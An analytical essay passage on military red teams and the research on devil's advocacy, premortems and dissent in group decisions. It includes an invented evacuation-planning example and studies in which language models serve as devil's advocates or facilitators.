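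The closure doesn't show that the method failed. French's statement mentioned other priorities, not poor results, and none of Gerber, Hendell or Oren cites an Army evaluation that found the red teams ineffective. The lack of any measured benefit probably made the school harder to defend. But $2.5 million is a very small sum for the Army, so I suspect the school had lost its senior supporters by 2020.

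### Proposals to restore them

Oren wants the Army to reopen a formal school and place trained red team members in every headquarters from battalion (about 600 soldiers) to corps. They would do the work as an extra duty, and the Army would add the 7J code to existing jobs such as plans officer, so it would need few new posts.

Oren's historical examples don't support the proposal very well. Two of them are the American invasion of Panama in 1989 and the deception that led German commanders to expect the 1944 invasion at the Pas-de-Calais instead of Normandy. Oren says both succeeded because planners understood the enemy, but doesn't describe a team challenging its own side's plan in either case.

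Oren also argues that AI cannot yet replace human red teams, citing a Marine Corps Forces Reserve trial that used ChatGPT as the red team in a war game. ChatGPT's individual recommendations were sound, but they did not form a coherent strategy. The trial's results appeared in July 2023, so they are poor evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

Gerber proposes having fewer permanent teams. Commands that constantly plan for major wars, such as those for Europe and the Indo-Pacific, would keep their own, while Africa Command or Space Command might need only outside reviewers at important moments. Every planner would get some training in testing assumptions, perhaps two hours for beginners. Each review of a plan would include an audit of its assumptions, and forecasts could prompt an earlier audit, for example if an allied government began to look unstable.

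Hendell is less hopeful about a revival and looks for the same spirit in the Army's new enthusiasm for innovation. Soldiers are developing equipment and procedures outside the slow purchasing system, and they question established methods in the process. But Hendell admits that their work is probably no substitute for disciplined study of one's own side and the enemy.

Oren's extra duties and Gerber's training for all planners would both spread the skills cheaply, but would make reviews somewhat less independent. Plans officers who audit a plan they helped write, for the superior who approved it, lack both distance from the work and a senior leader's protection. Gerber's proposal for handling dissent addresses this problem better by requiring commanders to hear the red team's findings and planners to record why they rejected any of them. Gerber borrows the idea from a 2015 rule for American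 intelligence analysts, but it also resembles the old procedure in Rome, where the advocate had to answer the promoter's objections in writing.

Gerber also wants the Defense Department to study which arrangements work in which commands before it pays for them. Such a study would provide the evidence TRADOC lacked in 2008, when it was about to put red teams in headquarters across the Army.

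## What military doctrine requires of a red team

The Army has given up most of its red teams, but American and British officers' detailed guidance on how such teams should work survives. Doctrine is the official guidance from which an armed force trains and plans, and much of the guidance on red teams has a weaker status. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officers of the US armed forces, issued Joint Doctrine Note 1-16, *Command Red Team*, in May 2016. The note is not binding, as Steven Aftergood pointed out in Secrecy News' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations* (2016). The director of the Army's red team school likewise wrote in the UFMCS handbook that its contents were not official doctrine. Among the formal manuals, *Joint Planning*, which covers operations by more than one service, has an appendix on red teams. Oren counted only ten mentions of red teaming in the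 more than 400 pages of the Army's manual on planning and orders, compared with 61 mentions in a Marine Corps publication.

These documents record practitioners' judgment and do not measure whether red teams improve plans. They agree on many points, but partly because their writers borrowed from one another. The Army's booklet of about 2008 quotes the Defense Science Board's definition, and NATO based its version, "alternative analysis", largely on an earlier British guide.

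### Independence

Joint Doctrine Note 1-16 recommends that red teams be "organizationally, physically, and intellectually separate from the intelligence function" so that the same institutional pressures don't shape both groups' work. An intelligence chief who supervises the red team can choose its questions, and a red team that shares the analysts' office hears their conclusions before forming its own. Intellectual separation is harder to arrange, because former analysts may bring their old office's habits to the red team. The note also recommends that different people approve the two groups' reports, even when both groups have studied the same problem. Otherwise, an intelligence chief who had told the commander that an enemy would not attack could soften a red team report predicting an attack.

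In practice, red teams have often been less separate than this. TRADOC allowed for red teams inside the intelligence staff, and Oren writes that most of them are still there. Money is one reason. Armed Forces Journal's *A better way to use red teams* describes a commander who had four red team posts paid for by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The commander gave two of them to the intelligence directorate for other work, then took one post each from operations, logistics and plans to fill out the team. This gave the red team a wider range of experience, but three of its five posts came from directorates whose work it might have to criticise.

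The Defense Science Board found a better arrangement in the Navy programme that looks for weaknesses in missile submarines. It reported to a senior official outside the submarine programme's management who could order corrections. It also had steady funding, very capable staff and access to details of the submarines. The board credited these features with keeping the programme effective for some thirty years. That explanation is reasonable, but it rests on one success, and the board did not look for programmes that had the same advantages and failed.

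A red team is "captured" when it loses its independence and comes to serve the interests of the people under review. This can happen without any pressure. The board warned that a team can capture itself by trying to work out what its sponsor wants to hear.

### Protected dissent

A red team usually works under a charter from a senior leader that sets out its task and authority. The red team at US Central Command dates from April 2006, according to a Foreign Policy article quoted on the blog Red Teams. Under its charter, the team was to offer the commander and staff other viewpoints, challenge common assumptions and anticipate unintended consequences. A member who questions a plan the general favours can cite the charter as an instruction to do so.

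A red team's charter is worth little unless senior leaders protect the team. The Defense Science Board wanted this protection so that a team's findings would be seriously considered, which "does not imply acceptance". The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) gives this role to a sponsor, who sets the question, defines the scope and grants the authority to pursue it. The sponsor must also make the wider organisation willing to hear criticism.

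The officers who took a red team to Baghdad with the 4th Infantry Division compared the role, in Armed Forces Journal, to that of a medieval court jester. A jester could mock a nobleman without being punished if he did it cleverly and for the good of the court. That protection could be weak, since the nobleman decided whether the joke was clever. The old Promoter of the Faith was safer because church law required him to object, whoever was pope. A red team that depends on one general's goodwill may lose its protection when that general moves on, and the board noted that Defense Department leaders tend to stay in their posts only briefly.

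Dissent also needs protection inside the planning group, where junior staff may know things the red team does not. The UFMCS handbook warns of "mind guards", senior people who keep a group from following certain lines of thought. It recommends having the most junior person speak first and collecting ideas anonymously. Everyone writes an idea on a card, and the facilitator shuffles the cards and copies the ideas onto a board. The group can then rank them by "dot voting", in which each person gets slightly more than half as many votes as there are ideas, say seven votes for twelve ideas, and may put several on one. In a small headquarters, though, people may guess who wrote a card from its subject.

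The UK Ministry of Defence warns that an unscrupulous sponsor may use a red team selectively for "hatchet jobs", for example by ordering reviews of a rival's projects but never of their own. A powerful sponsor would keep the team's members safe from punishment, but the rival's staff would learn to tell them as little as possible.

### Advice without command

TRADOC told commanders that red teams do not replace a staff or its products. The planners still write the plan, the intelligence officers still write the estimate of the enemy, and the commander still decides. One reason is that a commander answers for the whole operation and may have to accept a weakness in one place to avoid a worse one elsewhere, whereas a red team answers only for the quality of its criticism. Another is that planners would negotiate in advance with a team that had a veto, so the team would soon be helping to write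 every plan and then reviewing its own compromises.

Official guidance does not always keep to this limit. According to Oren, the Army's planning manual includes the red team in the planning team during "operational design", the early work of framing a problem and a general approach to it. The Defense Science Board went much further for red teams that challenge an entire organisation, suggesting that such a team might lead discussions towards a solution, plan how to carry it out and even manage the change for several months before disbanding. By then it would no longer be a red team in the ordinary sense, because it would be managing work that a red team should challenge.

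The more common failure is that nobody has to respond to a red team's advice, as Gerber found at Central Command. The British handbook tells sponsors to be ready to "accept and act on" the team's findings. If this means adopting every finding, it gives the team too much power, and the board's requirement that leaders give a red team serious and timely consideration is better. Gerber proposed that planners write down why they rejected a finding, which would give a commander some way to check that they had considered it.

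### Too close or too distant

The Defense Science Board listed the usual reasons why red teams fail. Some don't take their assignment seriously. Board members who had served on red teams said they had rarely received a clear objective. Some teams fall under the influence of the bureaucracy. Others are too far removed from the decision to influence it, or have so little contact with the blue team that it sees them as "just another sideline critic". Teams that leak their findings to outsiders also lose decision-makers' trust.

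Most of these failures involve a red team that is too close to the planners or too far from them. The board thought that running a red team well depended largely on managing the trade-off between independence and interaction. A team that works beside the planners every day learns what they know and why they made each choice, but it also comes to like them and to find their constraints reasonable. If it stays away, it keeps its own view but may criticise last month's draft or propose something the planners have already tried. Joint Doctrine Note 1-16 includes both aims. It calls for separation from the intelligence staff, and Inside Defense quotes its aim of improving "the integration of red teams into joint functions and operations".

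The Missile Defense Agency tried both ends of this range. One of its red teams, made up entirely of British citizens, studied the American missile defence system from foreign and unclassified American sources and had no direct contact with the people building it. This team was well suited to learning what an outsider could discover, but it could hardly judge whether the builders' private reasoning was sound. For closer work, the agency's director limited the red team to certain critical issues and used a separate "white team" to get red and blue to exchange information. A white team can ask blue for a document or press red to explain an objection without having a stake in either side.

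Organisations also often call in a red team too late, when they have spent too much to change course easily. Officers from US Joint Forces Command, which developed new ways for the services to fight together, told the board that they wanted red teams involved before large sums were committed, because that spending also commits people's egos and careers. But a red team that arrives very early and criticises too hard can kill a promising idea before anyone has developed it.

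The Defense Science Board found that many talented people lack the temperament for red teaming, and it particularly valued imagination. The UK Ministry of Defence wants a mixture of subject experts and good analysts who don't know the subject. It recommends four to eight members, ideally six, because smaller teams lack variety and larger ones are harder to run. By that standard, the US Army's teams of three officers were too small. But the ministry gives no data to support these figures, and it acknowledges in its handbook that there are no hard rules about a team's composition.

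### An invented plan, from charter to decision

Suppose a military headquarters is planning to evacuate 6,000 of its country's citizens from an allied capital threatened by civil war. The planners expect the ambassador to order the evacuation four days before fighting reaches the city. The citizens will drive to the airport, and aircraft will take out 1,500 a day, so the last citizens will leave just before the fighting arrives.

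In a signed charter, the commander asks the red team to determine only whether the plan will get everyone out before the fighting arrives. The team has two weeks and six members: a colonel as leader, an air transport officer, a logistics officer, a diplomat who has worked in the country, and two analysts who know nothing about evacuations. They may read every draft and question the planners. The planners may correct factual errors in the red team's report but not change its conclusions, and the report goes straight to the commander.

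The team uses four techniques from the UFMCS handbook. The school took the premortem from the psychologist Gary Klein and the other three from a textbook for intelligence analysts by Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson.

**Key assumptions check.** The group first writes the plan's central claim where everyone can see it, in this case "Four days are enough to fly everyone out." Next it lists every premise, stated or unstated, that the claim needs. It challenges each one by asking why it must be true, how confident people are and why, what could undermine it, and whether it was true once but no longer is. The group then cuts the list to the premises without which the claim fails. Here five remain:

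1. The ambassador gives the order four days ahead.
2. The roads to the airport stay open.
3. The airport stays open.
4. Aircraft can take out 1,500 people a day.
5. The embassy's register, which lists 6,000 citizens, is about right.

To decide where to start, the group draws a line between any two premises if one affects the other, and first questions the premise with the most lines. If the ambassador's order came late, people would travel during the fighting, when the roads or airport might close and chartered airlines might refuse to fly. The premise about the order therefore has three lines, more than any other.

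This method finds the premise that others depend on, which may not be the one most likely to be false. No lines connect the register to other premises, yet an error in it could ruin the plan on its own. The UK Ministry of Defence usefully adds a rating of each assumption as supported, caveated or unsupported. The red team finds that nobody has checked the register for three years, so it rates the register unsupported.

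In a premortem, the red team brings the planners together and tells them to imagine that the evacuation has already failed. Each person spends several minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure. They then take turns giving one reason at a time until nobody has any left. People may build on each other's ideas but may not judge them, and the handbook forbids even groans and eye-rolling. Afterwards, the planners look for a way to prevent each problem and make one person responsible for doing so. They keep the list and return to it as the plan develops.

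A transport sergeant writes that the aircraft could not refuel because the airport's fuel company had sent its staff home. Someone else writes that families would not leave without relatives who were not citizens. Neither problem was in the plan. The logistics officer takes on the fuel problem, and a planner asks the embassy what it will do about such relatives. The sergeant might never have told a room of officers that their plan was bad, but in this exercise everyone assumes the plan has failed and only has to explain why.

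**Devil's advocacy.** A red team uses devil's advocacy to challenge a single, strongly held view, such as the planners' continued certainty that the ambassador will act early. The team states the opposite, "The ambassador will give the order late", and builds the best case it can. It starts with the evidence the planners already had, especially anything they ignored, and then looks for new evidence. Finally, it checks the original view for faulty reasons, missing reasons and hidden assumptions.

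The planners' file shows that in an earlier crisis the embassy waited to order an evacuation until there was shooting in the suburbs. The planners had set this aside because a different ambassador was in charge then. The diplomat on the red team points out that any ambassador would hesitate, since an evacuation would signal to the world that the allied government may fall. The team also learns that the order needs approval from the foreign ministry at home, which could take a day. The red team's job is to show how strong the case for a late order is, even if its members don't believe the order will come late.

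**Team A/Team B analysis.** Some planners at the headquarters still expect four days' warning, while others now expect two at most. Team A/Team B analysis suits an important question like this, on which experts disagree, but it takes a lot of time and people. Each view gets its own team, which reviews the evidence and sets out its argument, logic, key assumptions and key evidence. Both teams use the same format. They then present their cases, criticise each other's and defend their own before an independent jury of colleagues. The jury can judge which case is stronger, ask for more research or recommend what to do next. The best-known example is a 1976 exercise in American intelligence.

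Three officers from another headquarters serve as the jury. They find the case for two days stronger, mainly because Team A has no example of an ambassador acting early. They also ask the embassy to check its register. The embassy reports an estimate of 9,000 citizens, who would need six days to leave by air.

The red team reports all this to the commander and suggests adding a second route by sea and sending troops to guard the airport before any fighting starts. The planners work out that ships could take another 1,500 people a day from a nearby port. Everyone could then leave in three days, but with only two days' warning, 3,000 people would remain. The commander approves the sea route and asks the ambassador to agree in advance on events that would trigger an early order. The commander decides against sending troops early, because the allied government might take it as a sign that its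 friends expected it to fall.

Following Gerber's proposal, the planners record the rejected suggestion and the reason for rejecting it. They also record that the commander knows 3,000 people could be left behind if the order comes late. If the allied government later asks for foreign troops at the airport, the reason for the rejection will no longer apply, and the next planner to open the file will be able to see that.

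### Separate teams or a shared mindset

A British headquarters might now do much of this without a red team. In 2021 the UK Ministry of Defence replaced its 2013 guide, which centred on independent teams, with a handbook built around a "red team mindset", in which individuals and ordinary teams apply quick techniques to their daily work. The handbook suggests, for example, letting everyone speak once before discussion begins, or checking assumptions when past experience seems to offer an easy answer. It still describes separate red teams as well.

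The ministry's argument begins with time and money. A separate team takes a while to assemble, overstretched organisations often can't spare the people, and events may move faster than a formal review. A deeper argument for the mindset is that a plan consists of hundreds of small choices, most of them made when no red team is present. By the time outsiders see a draft, the planners may have forgotten that some of its "facts" began as guesses. Only the planners can question a guess on the day they make it, and they are also less likely to resent their own criticism.

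The handbook cites the Chilcot Inquiry, the official British investigation of the Iraq war, which reported in 2016 that preparation and planning had been "wholly inadequate". The ministry thinks red teaming could have produced a sounder analysis. That may be right, but the example gives little support to the move away from separate teams. The inquiry also criticised the unjustified certainty with which officials had presented intelligence, and people who are already certain have little reason to use a quick technique for testing their beliefs.

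Oren wants something between a separate team and a mindset. Trained red teamers would take part in every step of the Army's seven-step planning procedure, not mainly when the staff compares its options or plays them out in a war game. They would come from across the organisation and include reservists with civilian careers. Oren's best argument is that problems enter a plan at every step. If the staff misunderstands its task at the start, a red team that arrives only to compare finished options may help it choose the best plan for the wrong task. The Defense Science Board also wanted continuous challenge while the services developed new ways of fighting.

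Defenders of separate teams fear that red teamers who join the planning will end up as planners. Before the joint note appeared, Armed Forces Journal's *Don't box in the red team* (2012) warned that doctrine might reduce red teaming to a way of understanding the enemy and the local population, and that independent teams would then disappear. Gerber describes a similar outcome, in which commands kept the teams that imitated the enemy but closed their review teams.

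The best argument for separating the red team from the planners is that people can't reliably notice their own blind spots. Someone who has worked on a plan for months wants it to succeed, and may honestly believe that a ten-minute check of its assumptions was thorough. The British handbook concedes most of this when it lists, among the advantages of external teams, that they have no investment in the plan and can bring fresh perspectives. It also defines red teaming as the "independent application" of its techniques, and planners reviewing their own work aren't independent.

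An organisation can also easily claim to have a red-teaming mindset. It can abolish its red team and announce that everyone is now responsible for challenging assumptions, but if a bad assumption then gets through, it is hard to identify who should have caught it. A charter at least specifies who must carry out the review and who must consider its findings.

The two sides disagree less than the argument suggests, because the UK Ministry of Defence still considers a separate team the best choice for longer exercises on complex problems. Whether planners can review their own plan depends largely on the technique. They can run a premortem themselves, because it mostly requires candour from people who know the plan well. Devil's advocacy against the commander's central assumption requires someone with less to lose, and a Team A/Team B jury is worthless if its members helped to write the plan.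 In the invented evacuation, the planners could have found the fuel problem in an afternoon, but they had already dismissed the evidence about the ambassador, which had been in their file from the start.

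## Experiments on assigned and authentic dissent

Military handbooks recommend devil's advocacy and the premortem based on experience. Psychologists and management researchers have studied such techniques in experiments with volunteers since the 1970s. The early experiments mostly tested whether an appointed critic is better than none, while later ones tested whether an appointed critic helps as much as someone who really disagrees.

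### Strategic decisions with and without a critic

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) gave groups of business students a company case and asked each group to recommend a strategy using one of three methods. A consensus group talks until every member can accept a recommendation. Under devil's advocacy, half the group writes a recommendation and the assumptions behind it, and the other half criticizes both until the first half has a version that withstands the criticism. Under dialectical inquiry, the second half must also write a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. For example, if the first half recommends building a second factory, the second half might propose paying a subcontractor. The two halves then debate. Team A/Team B analysis works similarly.

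Groups that used either form of conflict produced better recommendations and assumptions than the consensus groups, and dialectical inquiry led to the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more eager to keep working together. They also accepted the group's decision more readily, which matters if the same people have to carry it out.

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, looked for the source of structured conflict's advantage by comparing each group's work with the average quality of its members' individual work. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry did significantly better than their average member, but consensus groups did not. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus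 Approaches*, also found an advantage for structured conflict among fast-advancing middle managers, who had more experience than students.

De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report that Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, found that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who were not. The usual comparison in this literature was weak, however. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, describe it as an "expert-based" approach without conflict, in which people rely on an expert's recommendation that nobody criticises. A critique adds information as well as opposition, so some of the benefit may come from the information rather than the opposition.

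Researchers never settled whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry is better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Devil's advocacy took longer than dialectical inquiry but produced better assumptions, contrary to the 1986 result. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments in which business students and experienced managers played a business simulation. Dialectical inquiry left companies in a better long-term position than devil's advocacy or consensus did. Participants also liked it best, which again contradicts the earlier finding on satisfaction.

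Part of the trouble may be that experimenters used the same names for different procedures. Many comparisons also relied on a laboratory task in which people learn to predict a number from several unreliable cues, which is quite different from planning a factory. Schweiger and Finger (1984) found signs that the order in which people received the material affected the results, and they doubted that earlier experiments had implemented either method properly.

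### Role-players and believers

All the critics in these experiments were playing a part. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, suspected that listeners would respond differently to a sincere critic. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes her experiment. Each participant considered a compensation case and read arguments that she believed came from other people but that the experimenters had written in advance. On the first ballot, she learned that two others shared her preference for a low award. A third, B, either agreed too or argued for a high award. When B dissented, the participant learned either that this was B's true opinion or that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate.

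B's arguments were word for word the same in both conditions. Afterwards participants listed their thoughts about the case. Coders counted these and separated participants' own ideas from paraphrases of what others had written. People who had faced the devil's advocate mainly thought of further support for the view they already held. Authentic dissent did more to make people consider the case from other directions.

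One possible explanation is that participants assumed the devil's advocate privately agreed with them. Nemeth and her colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with three kinds of devil's advocate. Some participants knew that the advocate believed the assigned position, others knew that the advocate rejected it, and the rest did not know the advocate's view. This time the researchers measured the number and quality of participants' solutions. The authentic dissenter did better than all three advocates, including the one who held the same opinion but had been told to voice it.

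Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that a person who truly believes something different stimulates one's own thinking, whereas one cannot really argue with someone who is pretending. Discounting a role-player is also partly rational. If an engineer says that a bridge will not hold, her opinion is some evidence, because she knows about bridges and had no need to speak. If her manager told her to say so, only her reasons count. Those reasons should count just as much as before, but Nemeth's participants seem to have treated them mostly as something to rebut.

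Assigned dissent has another weakness, which the identical scripts could not show. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people told to play devil's advocate struggled to argue for points they did not believe, and so raised superficial objections. So a half-hearted advocate outside the laboratory may do worse than Nemeth's did.

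Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, tested assigned and authentic dissent on 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations. They formed some three-person groups whose members all favoured the same option and others whose members already disagreed, and told some groups of each kind to use devil's advocacy. They then checked whether groups sought information that supported their favourite option and avoided other information. Devil's advocacy reduced this bias, but real disagreement reduced it more. Confidence helped to explain the difference, since a group that is sure of its choice has little reason to read arguments against it.

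Both experiments found authentic dissent stronger than assigned dissent, but they differ on whether assigned dissent helps. Nemeth's devil's advocate strengthened people's existing views, while the one in Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' experiment made groups somewhat more willing to look at unwelcome information. The second result deserves more weight for organisations because the experiment had working adults talk face to face and measured what they did, whereas Nemeth's participants read scripts and listed thoughts. The two kinds of dissent may also work better together. In a later experiment, three-person groups repeatedly divided money between two options. Groups whose members disagreed and that also used a devil's advocate were the least inclined to keep putting money into their earlier choice.

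Real disagreement can improve a group's decision even when every member starts out wrong. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), 135 three-person groups chose among four job candidates. Each member had different facts, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining them, an arrangement psychologists call a hidden profile. Groups whose members initially favoured the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups whose members favoured different wrong candidates did significantly better, presumably because each member had to explain a preference and so brought out facts the others lacked.

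An organisation can replace devil's advocates with people who really disagree, as these findings suggest, only if such people exist and speak up. Experimenters get authentic dissent by putting people with different opinions in a room, or by writing it themselves, and the dissenter loses nothing by speaking. A major who doubts a general's plan may say nothing, in which case the doubt can't stimulate anyone else's thinking. The experiments compare the effects of dissent that has already been voiced, but the main reason for appointing a critic is to get dissent voiced.

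Red team members also need not be role-players in Nemeth's sense. An organisation can assign them to examine a plan without telling them what to conclude, and they can report only the weaknesses they believe are real. The Promoter of the Faith who had nothing to say against Charles Borromeo worked in this way. Listeners may still think "they have to say that", as they did of Nemeth's advocate who believed the assigned view. No experiment described here compares critics told what to argue with critics told only to look for problems, although most red teams are given the second instruction. A commander can still draw on the 2002 experiment by choosing red team members who already have doubts about the plan.

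### The premortem and the 30 percent claim

A premortem largely avoids the problem of role-playing, because everyone supposes that the plan has failed and can offer reasons they actually believe. Its reputation owes a good deal to a 2007 claim by Gary Klein, who popularised the technique, that people become 30 percent better able to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" when they imagine that the outcome has already happened. Klein was citing an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989).

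Collins, in *The premortem*, points out that the experiment did not show this. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington did not assess whether the reasons were any good, so the word "correctly" has no basis in the original result.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the complete premortem technique on 178 university students, who assessed a plan for a lockdown during an outbreak of H1N1 flu. According to Collins, the students worked under five conditions, and the premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing cons alone. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) found a similar drop among 53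 students who assessed a plan for responding to a university security breach. The effect was large (0.81 standard deviations). A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between doing the exercise alone and in a group, but it was too small to rule out a useful difference.

Less confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and neither experiment checked the students' confidence against how well the plan would work. Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) raised this objection to all the structured techniques that intelligence agencies teach in their review, *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence*. A technique that corrects overconfidence can cause underconfidence, and agencies had no way to measure whether this had happened. The reviewers also doubted that breaking a problem into small pieces makes judgment more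 reliable, since each piece adds another chance for error. Their main complaint was that agencies had adopted the techniques without sustained testing.

In one of the better tests of structured analytic techniques, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) studied 50 intelligence analysts, half of whom had just learned Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. Analysts using this technique fill in a grid that compares each piece of evidence with every explanation. Those who used it in the study judged probabilities slightly less accurately than colleagues who used no particular method. Averaging several analysts' estimates improved accuracy substantially. The technique is not a form of assigned dissent, but it comes from the same tradition as the key assumptions check and Team A/Team B analysis, whose apparent rigor is likewise not evidence that they work.

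A short lesson may be a quicker way than a premortem to make officials less sure of themselves. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) report in *Debiasing Training Reduces Confirmation Bias in National Risk Analysts* that training can also make analysts less inclined to favour evidence for what they already believe. A premortem is worth the extra hour only if it finds problems that a short lesson would not.

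Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) provide the best evidence that it can, in an experiment that Collins describes in detail. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and taught each team either premortem or brainstorming. Teams then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a proximity fuse. The torpedo had previously exploded only on contact, and the new fuse would make it explode near the target. Senior faculty scored the results without knowing which method each team had used, and counted a risk as good only if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility.

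Premortem teams found significantly more good risks than brainstorming teams and proposed better changes to the plan. They were also more likely to identify problems that had occurred in the real project behind the exercise and that its original planners had missed. This is much stronger evidence than a fall in confidence, but it comes from a single scenario and doesn't compare the premortem with a determined critic.

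*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021), written with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, reports a pilot and three preregistered experiments with 2,345 participants in total, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced overconfidence, but they also led people to blame their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. People who did premortems were no more likely than other participants to do anything to improve their results. The participants worked alone on small personal goals. A planning team that makes a named person responsible for each problem, as the UFMCS handbook advises, might act on its worries more often, but it could still list mainly outside problems, such as an indecisive ambassador or bad weather, and overlook its own mistakes.

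### Language models as devil's advocates

Researchers have begun to give the devil's advocate's job to large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, because an LLM has no career to protect and nobody has to stay on good terms with it. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried this with groups that had to predict risks, and found that it could improve decisions under some conditions.

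In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) put 414 people into 138 three-person online groups, each of which had to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. Like the 2006 experiment, this was a hidden profile task. Each member saw six facts about each candidate, four that everyone had and two that nobody else had. An LLM wrote to the whole group in a third of the groups and to each member privately in another third, while the rest had no help. Whenever someone posted a message, the model scored the likely value of three responses: summarising the discussion, encouraging a quiet member, or playing devil's advocate because people were agreeing too fast. It sent the highest-scoring response if the score was above 70 out of 100. The model had no access to the facts about the candidates.

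Without help, 15 of 46 groups (33 percent) unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 26 of 46 (57 percent) with help of either kind. The odds of success were 2.7 times as high with help (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 6.28), so the true benefit could be slight or very large.

This improvement is hard to attribute to dissent. Every group with an LLM could receive all three responses, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the devil's advocate from that of the summaries. The groups also didn't have groupthink, because the researchers had arranged the facts so that each member initially leaned towards a different candidate. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right person. Groups with an LLM were far more likely to vote unanimously, whether for the right candidate or a wrong one, and they sent nearly 60 percent more messages agreeing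 on a choice. The model may have helped people who already disagreed to reach a decision, which is useful but almost the opposite of what a devil's advocate is supposed to do.

An earlier and larger experiment found no such benefit. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay (2025) reports on 1,475 people in 281 groups who had to pick a city for a sporting event, another hidden profile. Groups had a human facilitator, GPT-4o as facilitator, a single message urging them to share information, or no help. Facilitation led people to share more, but it did not significantly change the final decision. Córdova and colleagues used the newer GPT-5, added the devil's advocate, and set a different task, and any of these could explain the different outcome.

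Two papers from a Korean team deal more directly with rank. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 12 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" discussed whom to promote and which contractor to hire. The researchers gave the seniors reasons to prefer a safe choice and the junior reasons to prefer an ambitious one, and told everyone that the seniors would decide whether the junior got a bonus. In one of each group's two discussions, GPT-4o questioned the emerging consensus about every eight messages. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), the junior in 12 of 24 groups could also send the AI a private message, which the AI reworded and posted as its own opinion.

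The estimates for juniors, on seven-point scales, were as follows:

| Juniors' rating | Without AI | Change with AI counterarguments | Change when the AI also relayed their views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe to speak up | 4.57 | −0.01 | −1.40 |
| Feeling of being marginalised | 2.99 | −0.53 | +0.96 |
| Satisfaction with the decision | 4.05 | +1.17 | −0.63 |
| Influence on the group | 3.50 | +0.43 | −1.24 |

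Counterarguments from the AI made juniors feel less marginalised and more satisfied, though the changes in safety and influence were too small to be statistically significant. The relayed messages made things worse on every measure. Juniors saw the seniors ignore their opinions when these appeared under the AI's name. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. This resembles the discounting in Nemeth's experiments, except that here the message expressed someone's real belief and the seniors had no way to know it.

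The 2026 paper is probably not an independent replication of the 2025 one. Both report the same average safety score for juniors with AI counterarguments (4.08) and the same standard deviation (2.15), which suggests that the later paper includes the earlier 12 groups. Neither task had a correct answer, so the papers can't show whether decisions improved. In the larger set, the final choice matched the seniors' preference about 80 percent of the time, so juniors may leave such a meeting more content without changing the decision.

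An AI causes different problems when people mistake it for a human colleague. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), two people worked with a contrarian AI that did not reveal it was an AI. They felt less safe speaking up than people in all-human teams (a regression coefficient of −0.67) and had worse discussions (−0.86). People may take objections less personally when they know a machine raised them, but may also find them easier to ignore.

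### Short tasks and standing teams

Most of these participants were strangers who met once, for at most an hour or two, and had nothing to lose by dissenting. The Korean experiments unusually gave some members power over others, but only over 5,000 won, a few dollars. An officer who contradicts a superior risks their career. That fear should make authentic dissent rarer than in a laboratory and formal protection more valuable, so the experiments may understate what an appointed role can do.

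An appointed critic may also lose influence over time. Colleagues may take a devil's advocate's objections seriously at one meeting, but by the tenth just wait for them to end. Laboratory groups also receive all their information from the experimenter, whereas a real red team has to get it from the planners, who can be slow to share files. The Missile Defense Agency had difficulty keeping up this exchange, a problem that does not arise in experiments where groups discuss job candidates.

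Research on established teams is less favorable to disagreement. De Dreu and Weingart combined studies of conflict in teams and found that teams with more disagreement about their work tended to perform worse and be less satisfied. A larger meta-analysis by de Wit, Greer and Jehn in 2012 found that the average correlation with performance was close to zero. These correlations can't show that disagreement does harm, because poor performance can also cause disagreement, but they offer little support for the idea that more disagreement is always better. *Distinguishing the effects of functional and dysfunctional conflict on strategic decision making* (1996) found in two samples of top management teams that conflict had contradictory effects on the quality of decisions and on members' acceptance of them. Arguments about a plan can help, but they easily become personal.

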